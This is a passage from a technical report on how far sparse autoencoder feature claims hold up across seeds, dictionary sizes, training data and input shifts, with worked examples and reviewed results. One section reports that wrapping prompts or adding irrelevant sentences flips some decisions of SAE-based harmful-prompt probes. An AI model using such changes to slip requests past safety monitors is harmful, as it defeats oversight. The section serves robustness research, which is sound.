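Suppose a mention of Einstein produces the activation $s + 0.5\,n_1$, a mention of Turing produces $s + 0.5\,n_2$, and so on for other scientists, where all these vectors are perpendicular and have length one. If the SAE can use only one direction per token and its dictionary has room for only one scientist direction, it will learn roughly $s$, which leaves out 0.25 of each activation's squared length of 1.25, or 20%. With a larger dictionary, it can give each scientist a separate direction and reconstruct the activations exactly. If the SAE can use two directions per token, it can combine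 $s$ with $n_1$ or $n_2$ without splitting the broad feature. Whether the feature splits therefore depends on both the size of the dictionary and the number of directions active at once, so the regime should include both.

The network is the same in all these cases, but the claim "This feature is active whenever the text mentions a scientist" may be true of a direction in the small dictionary and of no direction in the large one.

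Splitting can also mislead a researcher who matches features by direction alone. In the example, the Einstein direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with $s$ and 0.80 with the Turing direction. Both exceed 0.7, so the scientist feature would seem to have survived in the larger dictionary, although its match may not respond to Turing at all. The researcher should also check that matched features are active on the same tokens.

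The post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2. Of the directions in a dictionary of 3,072, 89% had a match in a dictionary of 12,288. Only 26% of the larger dictionary's directions had a match in the smaller one, but the smaller dictionary is a quarter of the size, so this is about the highest rate possible if each of its directions has one partner. The larger dictionary kept most of the smaller one's directions and added many more. These match rates don't show how many of the additions came from splitting and how many represented something new.

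Changing the number of active directions also had a large effect. In the post, only 43% of the directions matched between an SAE trained to use 16 directions per token and another trained to use 64.

### Rules for choosing a scale

A researcher could look for a gap in a spectrum to justify choosing 16,000 directions over 64,000. This assumes that the network's fine and coarse structure are clearly separate and that the researcher has chosen the right spectrum. The covariance matrix of $d$-dimensional activations has at most $d$ eigenvalues, so if superposition lets a network represent more than $d$ features, a gap in its spectrum can't reveal how many there are. A kernel that compares inputs can have more than $d$ eigenvalues, but they depend on the chosen inputs.

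Description length is another possible criterion. The researcher imagines sending all the activations as a message and chooses the dictionary that makes the message shortest. Naming one direction takes about 12 bits in a dictionary of 4,000 and 16 bits in a dictionary of 64,000. If recording its strength takes another 8 bits and each activation uses 20 directions, the small dictionary needs $20 \times (12 + 8) = 400$ bits per token. The large one needs 24 bits per direction, so it shortens the message at the same accuracy only if it can describe each activation with 16 directions or fewer. The message must also include the dictionary, but over 500 million tokens even 64,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions add only about one bit per token.

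This rule picks out a definite dictionary size, but that size depends on how precisely the researcher records the strengths and on which texts are in the corpus. A rare feature saves little space, however much it matters when it is active. The rule also assumes that the network divides its activations in whatever way compresses them best. It would pick out a dictionary size even for a network with random weights.

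The researcher could instead look for stability over a range of sizes. Suppose the French feature is active on nearly the same tokens in dictionaries of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 entries, but splits into separate features for French recipes and French law at 64,000. The researcher can then limit the claim to dictionaries of 8,000 to 32,000 entries. A different feature might split at a much smaller size, so this method doesn't produce one correct size for the whole dictionary. It also requires training several SAEs, and its result depends on how strictly the researcher defines "nearly the same tokens". But it assumes less about the network than the other two rules, and it directly tests whether the feature depends on dictionary size.

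### Changing the random seed

The artefact check extends this idea to other arbitrary choices. The researcher varies the seed, the dictionary size, the training data and the method, and keeps only the claims that still hold. The seed is the most arbitrary of these choices, since nobody thinks a random starting point reflects anything about the network.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the outputs of one layer of Pythia 160M. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They then paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still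 appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% of them.

Chance alone would almost never produce a similarity of 0.7, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 still differ, since only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

Unshared features could still have convincing labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

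The overlap fell as dictionaries got larger and as more directions were active at once. It was higher for SAEs trained with the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active directions and set the rest to zero. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap with smaller dictionaries and the older penalty method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reports that training runs at three layers were robust to a change of seed.

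Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 directions on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 96 seeds, which let them estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the networks and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

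The unstable features had less effect on the network on average. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions degraded less. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An unstable feature could still have a large effect on a few unusual inputs, since these hardly change an average.

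Unstable features tended to lie in a part of the activation space that was similar for every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many directions within this region work about equally well, and that the seed determines which ones the SAE learns. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the eighty, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A text can likewise be described either by French and formality or by their sum and difference.

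If this explanation is right, a researcher whose French direction changes with the seed should consider a claim about a subspace instead. The evidence for GPT-2 supports only a broad claim of this kind, because the unstable features occupy a region whose effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's. Even a random subspace that large would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

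### More data and different data

Longer training makes features more reproducible, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training activations | Features shared with the 500-million SAE, BatchTopK | Features shared, ReLU |
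|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active directions across a batch of tokens. ReLU SAEs are an older type that uses a sparsity penalty. The smaller runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled. The comparison may also make the smaller runs look better than they are. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same seed.

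Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. Both SAEs must have the same objective, their average losses must converge to the same values, training must find the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The last condition fails if several sets of directions are equally good, and then more data will not help. Paulo and Belrose attribute differences between SAEs to a failure of the third condition, since training can get stuck in many different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

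The choice of text seems to matter more than the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports these match rates for GPT-2:

| What differs between the two SAEs | Features that match |
|---|---|
| Type of SAE | 54–60% |
| Seed | 55% |
| Number of active directions | 43–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

(The first three rows are for SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the seed figure is for the largest dictionary.) The highest rate for different texts was between two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama. The lowest was between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. That low rate is unsurprising, since an SAE can't learn a direction for legal French from children's stories. The SAE trained on TinyStories may still describe the network well on that kind of text.

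*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other's. The difference was much larger when the paper used each dictionary to rebuild an independently found direction for refusing harmful requests. It took more than 32 directions from the Pile SAE to do better than a single direction from the chat SAE. The paper suggests that the Pile contains too few harmful instructions for the SAE to learn a direction for them. The comparison uses only one SAE per dataset, so some of the gap could come from the random seed.

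Training text can also affect how much the seed matters. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found that for Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with two different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had written, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions. The paper attributes the difference to text that is unfamiliar to the model. But in five other models, the model's own text usually gave slightly less overlap than ordinary web text, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The overlaps for Llama 3.1 8B were only 9–11%, perhaps partly because the SAEs were trained on just 150 million tokens.

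### Networks with random weights

If a method finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing, those features can't be evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on 100 million tokens from both the trained and the random networks. One version randomised all the weights, and another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. They also used the models' original weights from before training.

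For a sample of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in new text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network still turns a given token into a consistent vector, so it can have a feature for the word "est", and that feature can have an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An accurate label is therefore not enough evidence that a network has learned to recognise French.

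Changing the seed did distinguish trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialised copy. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random copy, a far smaller share of features was stable across seeds, even though many features still had high explanation scores.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features track known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. So high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE found its directions in the network.

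### Checking one feature

Suppose a researcher claims that at least 95% of the tokens on which a feature is active are French. The artefact check should test this figure as well as whether a similar direction turns up. For each new SAE, the researcher finds the closest direction, measures the French share of its active tokens on the original test sentences, and compares that share with the tolerance. When varying the training text, they should keep the test sentences fixed, because otherwise two things change at once.

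A few seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a feature reappears. If it reappears in all five new runs, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it reappears more than 55% of the time, because $0.55^5$ is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that it reappears more than 80% of the time takes 14 successes in a row.

A feature that fails part of the check may still support a narrower or different claim:

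| Result | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| The feature passes with every seed, size, corpus and method tried | One direction represents French, over the range of sizes tested |
| The directions change with the seed but span the same subspace | A subspace represents French |
| The feature splits in larger dictionaries | One direction represents French in dictionaries below a stated size |
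| The feature appears only with some training texts | The original claim, with the SAE's training text added to the regime |
| An untrained network gives an equally good result | The activations carry information about French, but not because of training |

### Biases that all the methods share

Surviving the check is weaker evidence if the methods share a bias. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated one such bias using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

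All 3,200 features were real, in the sense that each had helped to produce the data. But a researcher who compared these SAEs would find that only the common features reappeared consistently, and might conclude that the rest were artefacts. When a direction in one SAE's dictionary doesn't reappear in others, that is a good reason to distrust the direction, but a weak reason to think that the network doesn't represent the property.

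SAEs can also agree because of the texts. If French and formality always occur together, SAEs of every seed and type may find the same direction for formal French, and adding more SAEs would only repeat the mistake. All standard SAEs also assume that features are linear and sparse, so they could agree on a set of directions even if the network represents a property along a curve.

A more independent test would use a method with different assumptions, such as averaging the difference between the activations for French sentences and for their English translations. Joshi and colleagues describe a more general method, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some properties. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the properties that vary, up to their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if they always change together in the pairs,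 so a test of the French direction needs some pairs in which only the language changes.

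## Measuring how far the inputs can shift

A feature can reappear across every seed, dictionary size and method tested and still fail on text messages, because all of those tests can use the same newspaper prose. To measure how far the inputs can shift before the feature fails, researchers need a way to calculate how far the activations on new texts are from those on the original texts.

### The faithfulness gap

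*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called the faithfulness gap. The measure starts from the second-moment matrix $M$, the average of $hh^\top$ over all the activations $h$ recorded at one layer. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average of $(u \cdot h)^2$, which is the energy along $u$.

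The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that principal component analysis would find without subtracting the mean, so a change in the average activation also counts as a shift. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ are the energies along these directions.

The first $r$ eigenvectors span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. A researcher can compute one active subspace from newspaper prose and another from text messages. Comparing the dictionary with an active subspace requires a subspace of the same size from the dictionary. A dictionary of 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions normally spans the whole space, so Lim and colleagues keep only the $r$ perpendicular directions that best summarise the dictionary.

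Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects an activation onto a subspace. The faithfulness gap is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F = \sqrt{2\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sin^2\theta_i},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. The gap is zero if the subspaces are identical and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

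"Active" refers only to energy, so unless $r$ is large, the gap ignores weak directions that matter to the output.

Lim and colleagues prove two results about the gap. The first limits how far the active subspace can move when the inputs change:

$$\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}}\|_F \leq \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|_F.$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ is the difference between the $r$th and $(r+1)$th eigenvalues on the original inputs. If it is tiny, a slight change in the text can replace one direction in the active subspace with another, so the bound is loose.

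The proof compares how much energy the two subspaces capture. On the original inputs, the new subspace captures less than the old one, by at least $\gamma_{\text{old}}/2$ times the squared distance between them. On the new inputs, it captures at least as much as the old one. Changing the matrix from $M_{\text{old}}$ to $M_{\text{new}}$ therefore raises the new subspace's energy, relative to the old one's, by at least $\gamma_{\text{old}}/2$ times the squared distance. This increase is also at most the distance times $\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|_F$, so dividing both quantities by the distance gives the bound.

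The second result concerns the cost of a gap. Let the loss be the average squared length of the part of an activation that lies outside the dictionary's subspace. The new active subspace has the smallest loss of any subspace of its size. The dictionary's excess over this minimum satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \;\leq\; \text{excess loss} \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2,$$

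with all the eigenvalues measured on the new inputs. Whatever share of the strong directions the dictionary's subspace misses, it contains an equal share of weaker ones. Each exchange costs at least the difference between the $r$th and $(r+1)$th energies, and at most the difference between the largest and the smallest.

### A two-dimensional case

This example is original to this report, but it uses only Lim and colleagues' formulas. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and on newspaper prose the energy is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. With $r = 1$, the active subspace is the horizontal axis, and we assume the dictionary's subspace matches it exactly. The dictionary then loses 1 of the 10 units of energy.

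On text messages, suppose the same pattern of energies appears, rotated by 30 degrees. The gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30°$, or 0.71. The two matrices are

$$M_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 3.46 \\ 3.46 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The energy along the vertical axis, which the dictionary's subspace leaves out, has risen from 1 to 3. Lim and colleagues' second result gives the same answer. Both of its bounds equal $\frac{8}{2} \times 0.5 = 2$, and the best possible subspace would still lose 1.

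The first result is much less helpful. The difference between the matrices has a size of 5.66, and $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ is 8, so the bound is $\frac{2}{8} \times 5.66$, or 1.41. No gap can be larger than this when $r = 1$, so the bound excludes nothing. For a pure rotation in two dimensions, the bound is always exactly twice the true gap:

| Rotation | True gap | Bound from the size of the shift | Lost energy |
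|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.24 |
| 20° | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2.83 | 9 |

The bound can also be useless when nothing has rotated. If every energy doubles, from 9 and 1 to 18 and 2, the active subspace doesn't change and the gap is zero. But the size of the shift is 9.06, so the bound is 2.26.

A researcher can turn a tolerated error into a limit on the gap. Suppose they will accept a loss of up to 1.5 on the text messages, 0.5 above the minimum. The second result guarantees that the loss stays within this limit as long as $\frac{8}{2}\Delta^2 \leq 0.5$, so the gap can be at most 0.35, which corresponds to a rotation of about 14 degrees. They could then include "inputs with a gap of at most 0.35" in their description of the regime.

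Both the gap and the size of the shift depend on $M_{\text{new}}$, which the researcher can compute only from activations on the new inputs. The physicist in Rivat's example could estimate $r_0$ from the orbit of a distant planet, but nobody can estimate the rotation for text messages from newspaper prose. The limit that the gap measures is therefore still extrinsic. The gap's practical advantage is that researchers can compute it without labels, whereas testing the claim "95% of active tokens are French" requires someone to mark which tokens are French.

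### Gaps in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lim and colleagues first shifted the inputs to a small artificial network with 256 hidden neurons by gradually rotating and rescaling their pattern. As the shift grew, the gap and the reconstruction error also grew.

They then studied layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. For each model they trained an SAE and a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs the output of a layer's neurons from their input. They trained both on general web text or similar collections and tested them on three kinds of new text: web pages from after the model's training, company financial filings, and prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods.

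The table gives the gaps for $r = 64$, where the maximum is 11.31. The last column, which Lim and colleagues don't report, is the typical gap for a random subspace, $\sqrt{2r(1 - r/d)}$.

| Dictionary | Original text | Later web pages | Financial filings | Falsehood prompts | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 10.83 |
| Transcoder, Pythia | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 | 11.14 |
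| SAE, GPT-2 | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 | 10.83 |
| SAE, Pythia | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 | 11.14 |

For the transcoders, the gap distinguishes a mild shift from two severe ones. The SAE results are harder to interpret because the SAEs' gaps are already near the maximum on the text they were trained on. On financial filings, the GPT-2 SAE's subspace is further from the active subspace than a random subspace typically would be, possibly because the dictionary's subspace gives rare and common directions the same weight, while the active subspace depends mostly on the common ones.

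The SAE can still be useful on financial filings despite the gap of 10.98, because it can use all 24,576 of its directions, while the calculation summarises them with 64. Lim and colleagues also measured how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. For the GPT-2 SAE, the change in cross-entropy (the model's average prediction error) was 0.009 on financial filings, 0.019 on later web pages and 0.041 on the falsehood prompts. The reconstruction did the least damage on the text with the largest gap. The GPT-2 transcoder and the Pythia SAE also did the least damage on financial filings, although their gaps there were either the largest of the three or much larger than on later web pages.

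The gap is therefore better for tracking one dictionary over time than for ranking different kinds of text. Researchers who use it should report $r$ and two baselines: the gap on the original text, and the distance between the active subspaces of two random halves of that text, which shows how much of the gap is sampling noise.

### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues also propose a two-step method for reducing the gap, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer. It uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text.

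1. *Rotation.* The method keeps the part of the dictionary that lies in its $r$-dimensional subspace and rotates it onto the new active subspace. Many rotations would do this, and the method picks the one that changes the dictionary least.
2. *Refitting.* The method adjusts each direction so that the dictionary reconstructs the new activations as well as possible. It penalises directions for leaving the new active subspace or moving far from where the rotation put them.

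The encoder stays the same, so a given text activates the same features with the same strengths. Both steps have exact solutions, and the procedure took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia. Training a new dictionary took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and about four hours for Pythia.

Lim and colleagues tested each step separately for the GPT-2 transcoder on the falsehood prompts, with $r = 32$, which makes the maximum gap 8. The causal score in the table measures how far the model's score for a token falls, after normalisation, when they remove the 32 most important features. A higher causal score means these features account for more of the output.

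| Version of the dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation much worse. Two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different directions. For example, the French and formality directions span the same plane as their sum and difference. A rotation can therefore put the dictionary in the right subspace but point the French feature in the wrong direction within it. So a claim about a single feature can be false even when the gap is small.

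With both steps, the method beat retraining and four other alternatives on every measure for GPT-2, and on most for Pythia. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Lim and colleagues chose $r$ and the penalties separately for each kind of text, using held-out activations and the same sort of scores they later reported. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the causal score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

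Even a successful realignment doesn't extend the original claim. In one GPT-2 example, the correct next word was "American", and Lim and colleagues measured how much three features favoured words for nationalities over unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 with the adjusted ones, although the features were equally active in both cases. They warn that keeping a feature's activations the same doesn't guarantee that it keeps its meaning or effects. Here a feature is a direction, so the adjusted direction needs its own claim, with a regime that includes the new text. If the original direction doesn't work on that text, the text falls outside the original claim's regime.

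### New combinations of familiar concepts

Some shifts leave the subspace unchanged. The three unit vectors 120 degrees apart that stood for French, poetry and dates are an example. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect French at a strength above 0.5, using French poems without dates and English poems full of dates. A probe that reads along the French vector minus the dates vector does this perfectly on these texts. French at strength $a$ contributes $1.5a$, poetry contributes nothing, and dates at strength $c$ contribute $-1.5c$, so the researcher can set the threshold at 0.75.

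A French text with dates then gives a reading of $1.5(a - c)$, so the probe counts it as French only if $a$ exceeds $c$ by more than 0.5. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe finds only a quarter of the texts it should. Every activation is still in the same plane, so the faithfulness gap for $r = 2$ is zero.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this kind of failure, which they call compositional shift, on artificial data. They generated between 50 and 10,000 concepts, made a few of them active at a time, and compressed the result into fewer dimensions. The training data left out certain combinations of concepts, and the test data consisted mainly of those combinations. The task was to tell whether one concept's strength was above 0.5.

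They compared linear probes and four types of SAE with sparse coding, an older method. An SAE's encoder computes which features are active using one fixed formula learned from the training data. Sparse coding instead runs a new search for each activation to find the strengths $z_i$ that minimize the sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty.

The search doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in training, so a new combination is no harder to find than an old one. In the example with three vectors, French and dates at full strength add up to a vector pointing directly away from poetry. No other combination gives this activation if strengths can't be negative and at most two concepts are present.

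With the true directions, sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whatever the number of concepts. When it learned the directions from data, it scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, while a linear probe scored 83%. With more than 500, it did worse than the probe. At 10,000 concepts, the correlation between the recovered strengths and the true ones was about 0.3. SAE features had no consistent advantage over a probe at any size.

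More data helped sparse coding but not SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, 10 of them active at a time, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the correlation for sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs didn't catch up however many examples they had.

To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the sparse coding search. This made little difference, so the main fault was in the dictionary. Its directions were substantially wrong, and a better search can't recover a feature such as French if the dictionary has no direction for it.

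The success of sparse coding thus mostly shows what would be possible with the right dictionary. Nobody has the true directions for a language model, and sparse coding with a learned dictionary failed at 5,000 concepts, far fewer than a large model probably represents. On text classification with Gemma 2 2B, where the test texts resembled the training texts, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't test compositional shift in a real model.

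Anyone who makes a feature claim can still report which combinations of properties occur in the sample. With 20 properties there are 190 pairs, and a table would show readers which pairs nobody has tested.

### Evidence from image models

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs, and reports that their features improve generalisation to new kinds of input. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained SAEs on three image models using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained one linear classifier on the SAE features and another on the model's original embeddings (its final activations), and tested both on four collections with the same categories but different kinds of picture.

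Their own figures are mixed. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE features added or lost.

| Model | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Photographs chosen to be hard | Paintings, cartoons and sculptures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

SAE features did better in five of the twelve comparisons, but they lowered each model's average accuracy over the four collections. Some of the gains also have little to do with the shift. For CLIP, SAE features added 2.2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so most of the 2.4-point gain on new photographs probably comes from a better classifier. The strongest evidence for SAE features is DINOv2's gain on hard photographs, which is six times its gain on ordinary ones.

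Olson and colleagues suspect that SAE features hurt ResNet because it was trained only on ImageNet, which made its embeddings less general. This wouldn't explain why DINOv2 gained on sketches but lost almost nine points on paintings and cartoons. A person might expect a sketch to differ from a photograph at least as much as a painting does. So "works on unusual pictures" would be a poor description of a regime, and success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another.

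These results don't contradict the experiments with artificial data, because the two groups tested different shifts. Olson and colleagues changed the style of the pictures but did not deliberately withhold combinations of concepts.

### The same request in a different format

Inputs can shift even when their meaning stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 English prompts and varied each in six ways. Two were local edits to punctuation or wording, and the other four changed the text around the request, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or putting the request inside a format wrapper. They ran the variants through 27 public SAEs for eight language models and compared feature activations at the same point in the unchanged part of the request.

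Mei and Ma looked for features that changed a lot and consistently in one direction. In all 27 SAEs, changes to the surroundings moved these features more than local edits did. The changes were also repeatable. On variants that hadn't been used to select them, the features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features.

A claim tested on bare sentences may therefore fail when the same sentences appear inside a template, even though the template has nothing to do with French. The description of the inputs should include whatever surrounds the text, such as instructions, formatting and earlier messages.

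To see whether such changes matter, Mei and Ma trained linear probes on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the prompts. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the probes' decisions flipped, depending on the type of change.

Most of this did not show up in the usual summary score, AUROC, which stayed above 0.90 under every change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If a wrapper lowers every prompt's score by the same amount, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but some harmful prompts drop below the threshold. A claim about a monitor should therefore give its error rate at the threshold people will use.

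Because the probe is linear, its score changes by exactly $\sum_f w_f \delta_f$, where $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$ and $\delta_f$ is the change in its activation. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.8 above the threshold, and adding an irrelevant sentence changes three features, which contribute −0.5, −0.6 and +0.1. The total is −1.0, so the probe now classifies the prompt as harmless. A prompt that started 1.5 above the threshold would still be classified as harmful after the same change. This suggests that the regime should include a minimum margin as well as a minimum activation.

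A few features caused much of the probe's trouble with the new formats. When Mei and Ma reset about 20 features to their original values, the probe no longer made 72% of the mistakes that the new formats had caused. They changed only the probe's inputs, so this result doesn't show whether the model itself would have behaved differently.

### Flagging inputs in use

After deployment, a researcher needs to know whether a new input is inside the regime. They can't determine this from the feature's own activation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that an SAE feature can separate a concept perfectly on the tested inputs and still be active in large untested regions. In a standard SAE, a feature is active wherever $w \cdot h + b > 0$, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A text unlike anything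 in the training data can therefore activate the French feature strongly just by being far out on that side.

Requiring several features to be active at once encloses a smaller region, but shrinking the region this way is harder in many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a smooth, rounded region in $r$ dimensions, the part of the error that more features can remove shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of features. Halving this bound takes twice as many features in 3 dimensions and $2^{50}$ times as many in 101 dimensions.

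Another approach compares an input's whole pattern of features with the patterns on familiar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) does this for image classifiers. The method trains SAEs on several layers and stores the average SAE activations for each category of ImageNet photographs. The classifier assigns each new image to a category, and the method computes the cosine similarity between its SAE activations and that category's average. It flags the image if the similarity, averaged over the layers, is too low.

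The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the method misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The figures are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.5% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 6.2% |
| Medical images from COVID-19 patients | 7.7% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 15.2% |
| Textures | 20.2% |
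| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 26.9% |
| New categories similar to ImageNet's (NINCO) | 47.8% |
| New categories similar to ImageNet's (SSB-Hard) | 83.8% |
| Average | 26.4% |

The best of seven other methods missed 33.9% on average. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the new method missed 30.5%, slightly more than the best alternative. Using several layers helped because some corrupted photographs look normal at the last layer but stand out at earlier ones.

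The method is weakest on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, and misses between half and five sixths of them. A researcher would need it most for these inputs because they are easier to overlook than, for example, a handwritten digit among photographs of animals.

Even at the average figure, most alarms will be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are outside the regime. The method catches about 74 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so 13% of its alarms are correct. If the unfamiliar inputs are like those in SSB-Hard, it catches 16, and 3% of its alarms are correct.

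Karmacharya and colleagues tested only image models and left language for future work. For a claim about French, a researcher could replace the image categories with the kinds of text in the regime, such as news reports and editorials, and store the average features for each. The error rates for images would not apply to text, so the researcher would have to measure new ones on texts known to be outside the regime.

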